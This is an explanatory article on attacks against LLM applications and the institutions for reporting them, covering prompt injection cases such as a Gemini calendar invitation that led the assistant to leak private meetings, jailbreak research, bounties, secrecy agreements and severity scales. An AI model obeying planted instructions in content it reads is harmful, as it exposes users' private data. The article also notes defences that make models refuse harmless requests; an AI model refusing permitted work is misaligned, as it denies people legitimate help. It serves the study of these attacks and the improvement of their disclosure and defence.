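# Institutions for security research on attacks against language-model applications

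## How language-model applications are attacked and how flaws get fixed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should follow the text it has already received. An LLM application is a product that gives such a model instructions, data and often tools. Examples include a chatbot that can search the web, an assistant that reads a user's mail, and a program that writes and runs code. Attackers can exploit the text the model reads, the ordinary software around it, and weaknesses in the model's own safeguards. Security researchers look for the same weaknesses and report them to someone who can fix them. Some of the institutions that have developed around this reporting, such as disclosure policies, bug bounties, embargoes and public catalogues of vulnerabilities, come from conventional software security, while shared tests and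 incident exchanges for AI are newer. How well any of them works for LLM applications depends a good deal on the flaw, because so far only some flaws can be fixed permanently.

### The parts of an LLM application

Take an office assistant that files travel expenses. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses this example to lay out the parts of an agent, meaning an LLM application that takes actions through tools over several steps. The model reads photographs of the receipts and works out what to do next. Written instructions tell it, say, to flag any charge above a hundred dollars. Tools connect it to the expense system, to email, to a calendar. The environment settles which files, websites and accounts lie within reach. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the tools, checks permissions and handles the model's output. (Anthropic counts the instructions as part of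 the harness. For security it helps to keep them apart, since a programmer can repair a bug in software, while an instruction is only more text for the model to read.)

The agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model plans again. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill, for example, the agent may fetch the company's travel policy. Anything it fetches, whether a policy document or an email from a stranger, is added to the text from which the model predicts its next step. Outsiders can write some of this content, which gives them a way to attack the agent.

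The parts of an application often come from different parties. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes among the companies that deploy an agent, those that provide its tools or harness, the merchants and websites it deals with, and its users. Deployers, for instance, can confine the agent to a sealed-off environment and give it only the access it needs. Careful work by one party does not make up for carelessness by another. Anthropic notes that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions.

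### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

SQL injection, an older attack, helps explain the difficulty. A website includes a visitor's text in a database command, and a malicious visitor types something that the database executes. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database engine separately, so that the engine never treats any input as part of the command.

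In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs offer no place to separate instructions from outside content. The developer joins both into a single prompt, and the model predicts the next piece of text from all of it. In his example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The model may comply. This is prompt injection, text that makes an LLM application follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is hidden in content the application retrieves.

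Developers have tried to supply the missing boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of text as the system's instructions, the user's words or the output of a tool. Training is supposed to teach the model to use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal representation of text follows these tags. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output, and found that the style of the words outweighed the label. Across four models, the classifiers still assigned the text to the user with an average probability of 76 to 88%, and to the tool with at most 20%.

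The same measure predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a secret file while summarising a web page, the success rate rose from 2% for the planted commands that the classifiers rated least user-like to 70% for those rated most user-like.

This slightly qualifies David C's argument. As he says, nothing in the architecture separates instructions from data, but models do internally represent who is speaking. They base this on the text's style, its position and its claims about who is speaking, all of which an attacker controls. Ye and colleagues list two open research questions: whether a different design or training could create a stronger boundary, and whether their findings hold for models larger than the 20 to 120 billion parameters they probed. David C claims only that there may never be a complete fix.

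### The Gemini calendar invitation

In January 2026 the security company Miggo published a case that shows the whole path from planted text to leaked data. Google's assistant Gemini can read a user's Google Calendar, including the titles, attendees and descriptions of events, to answer questions about the day. So anyone who can send the user an invitation can write text that the model can read.

Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) describes an attack in which Miggo's researchers created an event, wrote instructions in everyday language into its description and sent the invitation to the target. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether Saturday was free. Gemini then loaded the relevant events, including the planted one, and followed the instructions. It summarised the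 target's private meetings on a particular day, wrote the summary into the description of a new calendar event, and answered that the slot was free. According to Miggo, in many company calendars the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes this as happening without user interaction. That is right in that the victim never opened or approved anything, but the victim's own question triggered the attack. Nothing in the planted text looked like an attack. It asked for a summary of the day's meetings and a new event, both of which a user might well request, so a filter that searches for suspicious strings would have had little to catch.

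Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) had named calendar invitations as a possible carrier of malicious instructions seven months earlier. It described five layers of defence, including classifiers that look for such instructions and a request for the user's confirmation before risky operations such as deleting an event. Google added further defences after another firm, SafeBreach, demonstrated a calendar attack in August 2025, but Miggo's text got past those too, as Çıtak (2026) reported in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*. Miggo then told Google, which confirmed the finding and, according to Security Boulevard, "mitigated" it. The account does not identify a specific defect that Google removed. Users had nothing to install because Gemini runs on Google's servers.

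### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

People who handle such reports come from safety engineering, software security and AI research, and their vocabularies overlap. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a paper that proposes a common reporting form, define four terms:

- A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. This is the broadest term. A flaw need not involve malice, and it need not have hurt anyone yet.
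- An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations.
- A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.
- A vulnerability is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

The paper defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same way and distinguishes them only by which profession uses them. Safety engineers use "hazard", and security professionals use "vulnerability" for threats to software.

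The catalogue the software industry relies on, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), uses a narrower definition. According to NVIDIA's summary of CVE policy, a vulnerability must be a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker can use such a weakness to read secret data, alter data that should stay intact or take a service down. If a user can talk a chatbot into writing abuse, the chatbot has a flaw in the FLARE-AI sense but, on this reading, probably not a vulnerability.

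The calendar case shows how easily hazards and incidents are confused. The OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the case as an incident with realised harm because private data "could be stolen". That looks wrong under the FLARE-AI definitions, since conditions that could allow data theft are a hazard, and press accounts describe a demonstration by researchers with no outside victim. Software assigned the label and the OECD does not vouch for it, but incident counts based on such entries will include this case.

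### What can repair a flaw

Some flaws are ordinary programming bugs in the harness. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported one in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension through which Anthropic's model can read a user's mail and documents. The extension waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but it never checked that the click came from the user, so another extension could forge one. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity, and critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking. A programmer can fix the bug without any theory of language models by adding the missing check, which closes that route for everyone who runs the corrected version.

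Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a problem one "solves" before moving on, and describes Google's ongoing process for defending against it. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack generators, paid outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate and enter it in a catalogue. Software then generates variants, which Google uses to retrain its classifiers, reword the instructions given to its defensive models and harden Gemini itself. Because retraining takes time, Google makes quick configuration changes in the meantime, such as adding a rule that blocks a text pattern. It then compares the results of simulated attacks with and without the new defence. Gavish says that attacks now succeed less often but gives no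 figure.

The other approach is to accept that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and to limit the resulting harm. David C favours this and repeats a rule from a public exchange between two developers. The rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This would presumably have stopped the calendar leak, because a stranger who sends an invitation has no right to read the user's other meetings. It would also have made Gemini less useful, because after reading an invitation it could no longer do much with the rest of the calendar.

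A model's vulnerability to prompt injection depends heavily on its setting, so a single injection rate for a model seems hard to justify. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) compares test results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. In a constrained coding environment, an attacker who adapted his attempts failed all 200 times, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. WorkOS, a software vendor, attributes the gap solely to the actions available to the model, but the two settings presumably also differ in what the model reads, which may contribute to the gap.

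Many published cases combine an injection with a software bug, and the patch fixes the bug. The Hacker News describes one in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The editor trusted certain shell commands by default, so planted text could lead to the attacker's code running on the user's machine. Correcting that default closes this route to the machine but doesn't make the model less likely to follow planted text.

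A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should block. The attacker is usually the user, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. Refusals come from training, so a developer has no defective line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model on the new attack or add filters around the model, but a variation of the attack may get past either defense. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and well-known jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4% of the time (the jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's own reports). A new attack that imitated the style of the model's own reasoning succeeded 17 to 52% of the time against the three GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time against the other three. When the researchers removed that style but kept the attack's argument, average success fell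 from 61% to 10%.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well resist this attack. The gap between the two sets of figures should still worry anyone who relies on safety tests, because near-perfect scores against known attacks did not predict how the models would fare against the new one. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised attack patterns. They add that more memorising has a drawback, because a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will also refuse legitimate ones.

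### The ordinary security cycle, and where it stops fitting

Software security has a settled routine for handling flaws, which CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, or if necessary to a coordinator. The vendor checks the report and ranks it against others. While the vendor works on a fix, both sides keep the flaw secret to protect users who do not yet have a repair, a period called the embargo. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, for example, asks the reporter not to publicise details during this period, commits OpenAI to treating the report as confidential, and has the two sides coordinate a disclosure date once "a solution or sufficient mitigation" is in place.

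Then the vendor publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the vulnerability and its fix, usually under a CVE identifier that gives everyone the same name for it. More than 530 organisations can issue these identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Finally, users upgrade. A harness bug can go through this process without difficulty. For CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that allowed command execution, Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* lists Anthropic's advisory and the remedy. Companies need to update to version 1.0.111, and they can check whether they have done so.

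Prompt injection reports can be hard to validate. An attack that works 17.8% of the time fails on most tries, so a vendor who tests it once may dismiss a sound report. It is also unclear when the flaw counts as fixed. If disclosure waits for a fix, and the fix only lowers the success rate, someone has to decide what rate is low enough. OpenAI's phrase about sufficient mitigation leaves that threshold undefined.

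An advisory also needs to name a product and a version, which can work when the damage runs through a product's own code. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces the record of a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software projects, that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue by prompt injection. The record credits the researcher and lists the repaired versions, 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, as it would for any other bug. When the weakness lies in the model, the people who run the CVE catalogue hesitate. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should receive identifiers. Its drafters emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA likewise says that an individual model is usually the wrong scope for a CVE, though it releases models and so has a stake in the answer.

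The usual disclosure process can exclude jailbreaks as early as the reporting stage. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that these policies seldom accept them. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text also doesn't qualify for a CVE, which requires a broken security guarantee. Some attacks work on many companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues point out that the finder must then notify each company separately. Publishing when one vendor is ready may leave the others exposed.

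How a fix reaches users depends more on who runs the software than on the flaw. People who run an agent on their own machines have to upgrade it themselves. The vendor of a hosted service updates it for everyone at once, which is quicker, but outsiders may have no version number to check. Researchers may therefore have to retry the attack to learn whether the fix still works, and the vendor's terms determine whether they are allowed to.

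## Vendors' disclosure policies, bounties and secrecy terms

A person who finds a flaw in an LLM application will usually report it first to the company that makes the application. What happens next depends on the company's published terms, if it has any. Some companies run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope. Others run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports but does not pay for them. The procedure for reporting ordinary software flaws is well established, but someone who finds a jailbreak may have nobody to report it to, or may have to give up the right to talk about it.

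### From report to reward

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's public bug bounty follows the usual steps. It runs on HackerOne, which hosts such programmes. The finder submits one vulnerability per report, with a working demonstration and enough detail for Anthropic to reproduce it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, then decides whether the flaw is real and within scope.

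What a vendor counts as a vulnerability can depend on fine distinctions. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who switched the mode on responsible for this, and doesn't count it as a vulnerability. It does count ways to bypass the dialog in which Claude Code asks permission to run a command, but it is already working on a general fix for these and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates.

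Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a vulnerability. Several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause earn one bounty. A report that leads only to a clearer warning in the documentation earns $100, at Anthropic's discretion.

The last step is permission to publish. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, but it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until they have its written confirmation. The policy itself sets no deadline for that confirmation, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. In its responsible disclosure policy, Anthropic also encourages researchers to report similar flaws to other companies and asks them to send a separate report to each affected organisation.

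The procedure can handle serious findings. Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, relays a Wall Street Journal account of one such report to OpenAI's bounty. Researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, used Anthropic's Claude to find a vulnerability in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's community forum. Login tokens they obtained through it also worked for ChatGPT and GitHub. They reached an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository, and proved their access by submitting a proposed change to the code. OpenAI reviewed its systems and fixed the vulnerabilities. Although an AI model helped find the flaw, it was in conventional software, so the fix didn't depend on whether a model could be patched.

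Anthropic's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false model output worded as fact). The company gives an email address for these instead.

### A survey of 264 AI vendors

To find out how common such exclusions are, Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected AI companies' disclosure policies. They compiled a list of 264 companies from product lists that Gartner, a market-research firm, keeps for nine AI categories. They then searched bounty platforms, the web, each company's site and a directory of security.txt files, in which websites state how to report flaws. They found ways to report flaws at 168 of the companies, 48 of which mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two researchers had first coded 100 units independently and agreed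 well, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.82.

They added two comparisons. Archived versions of the policies gave them 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025. They also set the policies against 320 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, and against papers from four security conferences. (The abstract counts 260 papers and the method section 359.)

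Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel. Another 40% paid bounties, 16% took reports without paying, and the remaining 21 gave little more than a contact address. Across the whole sample, 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks. Companies that provide models did better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% having no channel.

The figures on scope are based on far fewer companies. Each share in the table below is a proportion of the policies that take a position on that type of flaw.

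| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but its counts work out to 14%. The denominators are so small that the jailbreak figure would move by nine percentage points if one vendor changed its policy. Of all 264 companies, about 4% expressly accept prompt injection and about 1% jailbreaks. The rest don't necessarily refuse them. The policy of Cursor, the code editor, doesn't mention AI, but Cursor has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection.

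In explaining their exclusions, eight vendors said they wanted a demonstrable impact, and seven said they regarded the behaviour as expected. Five objected that the problem was hard to reproduce (in Meta's words, "cannot consistently be reproduced"), four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch it. The objection about reproduction is a problem for attacks that succeed only some of the time.

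Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles:

- Forty-six (17%) are proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in some detail which AI reports they want. Twenty-nine merely add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. Eight, including OpenAI at the time, keep AI issues out of the main programme but offer an unpaid side channel.
- A further 115 (44%) are silent. They take reports, and their policies don't address AI flaws. For 49 of them the platform that hosts the policy has added a category for AI flaws to its form, which tells the finder nothing about whether the company will accept the report.
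- The other 103 (39%) are restrictive.

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last group, because only seven of its 103 companies refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind. The counts also don't quite match, since the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse make 53 that take some position on AI, while the paper gives 48 as the number that mention AI vulnerabilities.

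Bounties varied less in what they paid for AI flaws than in which ones they covered. Only 33 published what they pay for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used their ordinary price list, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of comparable severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw.

Archived versions of the policies show that most of these changes are recent. Tripadvisor made the first, an exclusion, in December 2018. Asana, a maker of project-management software, supposedly invited reports of prompt injection in 2020, but the paper gives March in one place and June in another. Both dates are more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so this may well be an error. Seven companies changed their AI terms in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. At that pace, the policies have probably changed again since the observations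 ended in August 2025.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the recorded incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. This gap is weaker evidence against the policies than it seems, because journalists notice a chatbot's offensive remarks, while a vendor may fix a data leak without anyone outside hearing about it. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They recommend only that vendors keep a channel for content reports and track the trends, not that they pay for the reports.

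### Whether AI flaws need separate policies

The survey is relevant to a disagreement about what counts as an AI vulnerability. On one view, a failure's result matters more than its cause. If a customer's data leaks, the vendor should pay for the report whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. A policy that covers leaks already covers both, so the vendor only needs to add its AI products to the list of things researchers may test.

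The counts support this to some extent. Every policy that took a position on unauthorised data access accepted reports of it, and most of the excluded flaws were named after a technique, such as jailbreaking, or after a consequence outside traditional security, such as hallucination. Piao and colleagues compare vendors to the makers of spell-checkers, whom nobody expects to stop their product from improving the grammar of abusive text. They infer that most vendors take this view because 82% have no AI-specific terms. That inference looks weak, because 96 of those 216 companies have no policy of any kind, and the lack of a policy is little evidence of a company's position on prompt injection.

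The opposing view is based on how jailbreaks are fixed. Patching a line of code won't fix one, so the report has to go to whoever trains the model or its filters, quite possibly in another department. OpenAI argued that model security issues don't suit bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues take statements like this as an acknowledgement that companies ship products they cannot fix, or at least not directly. They also note that some of the companies that process the most reports, including Microsoft and Google, have written detailed AI terms. A more hopeful version of this view is that safeguards improve when people attack them, and Anthropic expanded its bounty to cover jailbreaks for that reason.

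The two views are closer on prompt injection than they seem. An ordinary policy can settle whether a data leak is eligible, but not when an attack that works only sometimes counts as reproduced or fixed. A few lines on these points would help even a vendor that thinks AI flaws are no different from other flaws. Jailbreaks are harder to fit into an ordinary policy because they break the vendor's own content rules. A policy written around data secrecy and control of machines doesn't mention those rules, so it gives no guidance to someone who finds a jailbreak.

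### Reporting a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that people who find jailbreaks have no good way to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Both look for jailbreaks themselves, so they have first-hand experience of the current disclosure terms and an interest in better ones.

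Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the large developers as of August 2026. They report that OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which cover issues such as authentication flaws and access to other users' accounts. The survey does not discuss Microsoft's bounty. According to Piao and colleagues, that bounty was among the more developed in 2025, with its own severity table for AI flaws and more revisions to its AI terms than any other vendor's.

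SpaceXAI asks researchers to report model issues by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to the company's reporting address about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. We can't tell from one case how the company handles reports in general, but a report this serious clearly deserved an answer.

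In the policy that Piao and colleagues studied, Google kept jailbreaks out of its bounty on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that complete mitigation may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a related argument from Google, that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", for which it prefers the feedback tools inside its products. They reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

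Both claims can be true, because a vendor can block a known class of attack quickly without ever blocking every class. But Google's argument explains why it doesn't promise a complete fix better than it explains why it doesn't want the report. The feedback tools are also a poor substitute, because they let a user flag a particular answer but have no room to explain the method that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a form for unlawful content with no guarantee of action.

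### What the confidentiality agreements forbid

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes one of the two weapons bounties in detail. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a version of Anthropic's most advanced deployed model that has the same classifiers (filters that check requests and answers) as the public one. They look for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers across the questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new one, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are under an internal rubric.

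Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's express consent, they may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones", or share the questions, classifier details, information about the models or other participants' names. The agreement has no stated end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe OpenAI's terms as similar, quoting them as covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

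Secrecy terms are meant to stop people from using a working jailbreak to extract dangerous information before the developer has responded. For biological weapons, the possible harm is very large. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to how long the secrecy lasts and how much it covers. Under the older custom in software security, the embargo lasted a few months, and a finder could meanwhile tell other affected parties in private. Under the current agreements, it is unclear whether a finder may warn a second company whose model fails in the same way. They propose that agreements protect the full prompts and the harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions for governments and other affected developers.

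There is a case for keeping jailbreaks secret longer than software bugs, because a variation on a blocked jailbreak may still work, so the details of a "resolved" one can remain useful to an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also withhold prompts. But this risk is only a weak reason to stop a researcher from telling a government or a company that could protect its own users. The case for allowing those two kinds of disclosure therefore seems stronger than the case for general publication.

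Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to how developers grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own products, using rubrics that outsiders often can't read. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, which gives them a motive to mark a finding down. A jailbreak that one company puts in its top category may hardly interest another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an expert in, say, biosecurity to tell whether a finding qualifies, and ideally an appeal to an independent expert. In the longer run, they would have a clearinghouse grade findings for all developers. Anthropic has an obvious reason to keep its biological questions secret, but that reason doesn't clearly extend to its standard for grading the answers.

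Nobody knows how many researchers these terms drive away. The essay cites critical comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty, including one from a user who was interested in the subject but thought that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". These comments are only anecdotal evidence, and the evidence is no stronger for the suggestion that companies ignore reports because a written record of a known risk might help someone sue them later. Legal scholars have described that incentive, and OpenAI for a time supported a bill to limit developers' liability. But an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave more or less concede.

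### The open programme for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has since opened a channel on different terms, after a jailbreak report led to the temporary withdrawal of two of its models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

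Anthropic judged the report minor. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic's response took less than three weeks, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply to Google, at least for a single narrow technique.

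When the controls ended, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it, anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. They receive no money. Anthropic now has three sets of terms, depending on the kind of flaw:

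| | Public bug bounty | Model safety bounty | Fable 5 cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| Entry | Open | By application | Open |
| Payment | Yes | Up to $35,000 | None |
| Publication | After written confirmation | Only with express consent, even after a fix | After agreeing the timing |
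| Telling other vendors | Allowed | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference between the two jailbreak programmes better than the severity of the risks does. The timing fits, since Anthropic announced the cyber programme in the same post as the end of the export controls. Another possible explanation is that people who defend computer systems need to know about vulnerabilities, and their profession has long experience with publishing them, whereas few people have a legitimate use for a method of getting answers about biological weapons. This could justify stricter terms for biology, but it wouldn't explain why those terms contain no provision on warning another developer.

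### Grading a jailbreak

The Fable 5 dispute was largely about how serious one jailbreak was, and nobody had an agreed way to answer that. Anthropic has drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a significant acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
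- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

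The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Assessors may not lower the resulting level, but they may raise it, for instance when no early fix is possible or when the jailbreak exposes a severe new vulnerability in widely used software.

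Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial and the jailbreak correspondingly severe. A jailbreak that leads to the same finding today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

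Anthropic has published no severity level for the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the capability gain would presumably be zero and the report would be graded CJS-0, regardless of its breadth and ease of use. If the government had accepted such a grade on 12 June, it might not have restricted the models. But the grade depends almost entirely on the comparison with other models, which Anthropic made itself, about its own product, while it wanted the controls lifted. Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but that finding concerns the safeguards in general and is little evidence of how serious this jailbreak was.

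A published rubric partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint, since an outside expert can now dispute a grade. The ban on lowering a level also removes one way to understate a finding's severity, but the vendor still assigns the scores. The capability criterion is awkward because a jailbreak counts as less severe as other companies' models become more capable or less restricted. If a rival's model counts as an existing tool even when it also needs a jailbreak, a technique that works on every company's model could earn a low grade from each of them.

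A newer proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes version 1.0 of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyberattacks and scores much the same four criteria from zero to three. Two criteria measure severity and two measure likelihood, and they combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most, setting both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A score of three means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system in the meantime. It also stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the vendor should then deal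 with it under its usual policies.

### What safe harbour covers

Researchers who test a product without permission may break its terms of use, and possibly the law. Many vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Two thirds of the AI-specific policies that Piao and colleagues studied contained one, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI.

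How far a safe harbour protects researchers depends on its wording. In its public bounty, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows the policy, but reserves the right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. The promise does not mention closing the researcher's account. It is also unclear whether it protects someone who tests jailbreaks, which the bounty excludes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see this as a general problem, because asking a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, and a security programme's safe harbour may not cover activity the programme excludes.

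HackerOne (2026) published a standard text in January to close this gap. Companies that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne has offered a similar text for conventional security research since 2022. That text defines good faith in terms of testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not cover a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text. The new text expressly includes attempts to bypass a model's safety measures.

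HackerOne's guidance also recommends that a company not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic reserves "sole determination", which falls short of the first recommendation. New programmes on the platform get the conventional safe harbour by default, but companies have to switch on the AI version themselves. Adopting the AI version doesn't enlarge a programme's scope, so a company can promise not to sue over jailbreak research and still decline to pay for it.

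Testers need such promises because US law is broad and somewhat unclear on this kind of testing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, penalises access to a computer without authorisation, so a vendor's statement that it authorises good-faith research is directly relevant to whether a tester has broken the law. According to HackerOne, such a statement may also help the vendor, because some privacy laws distinguish authorised access from a data breach that the company would have to report.

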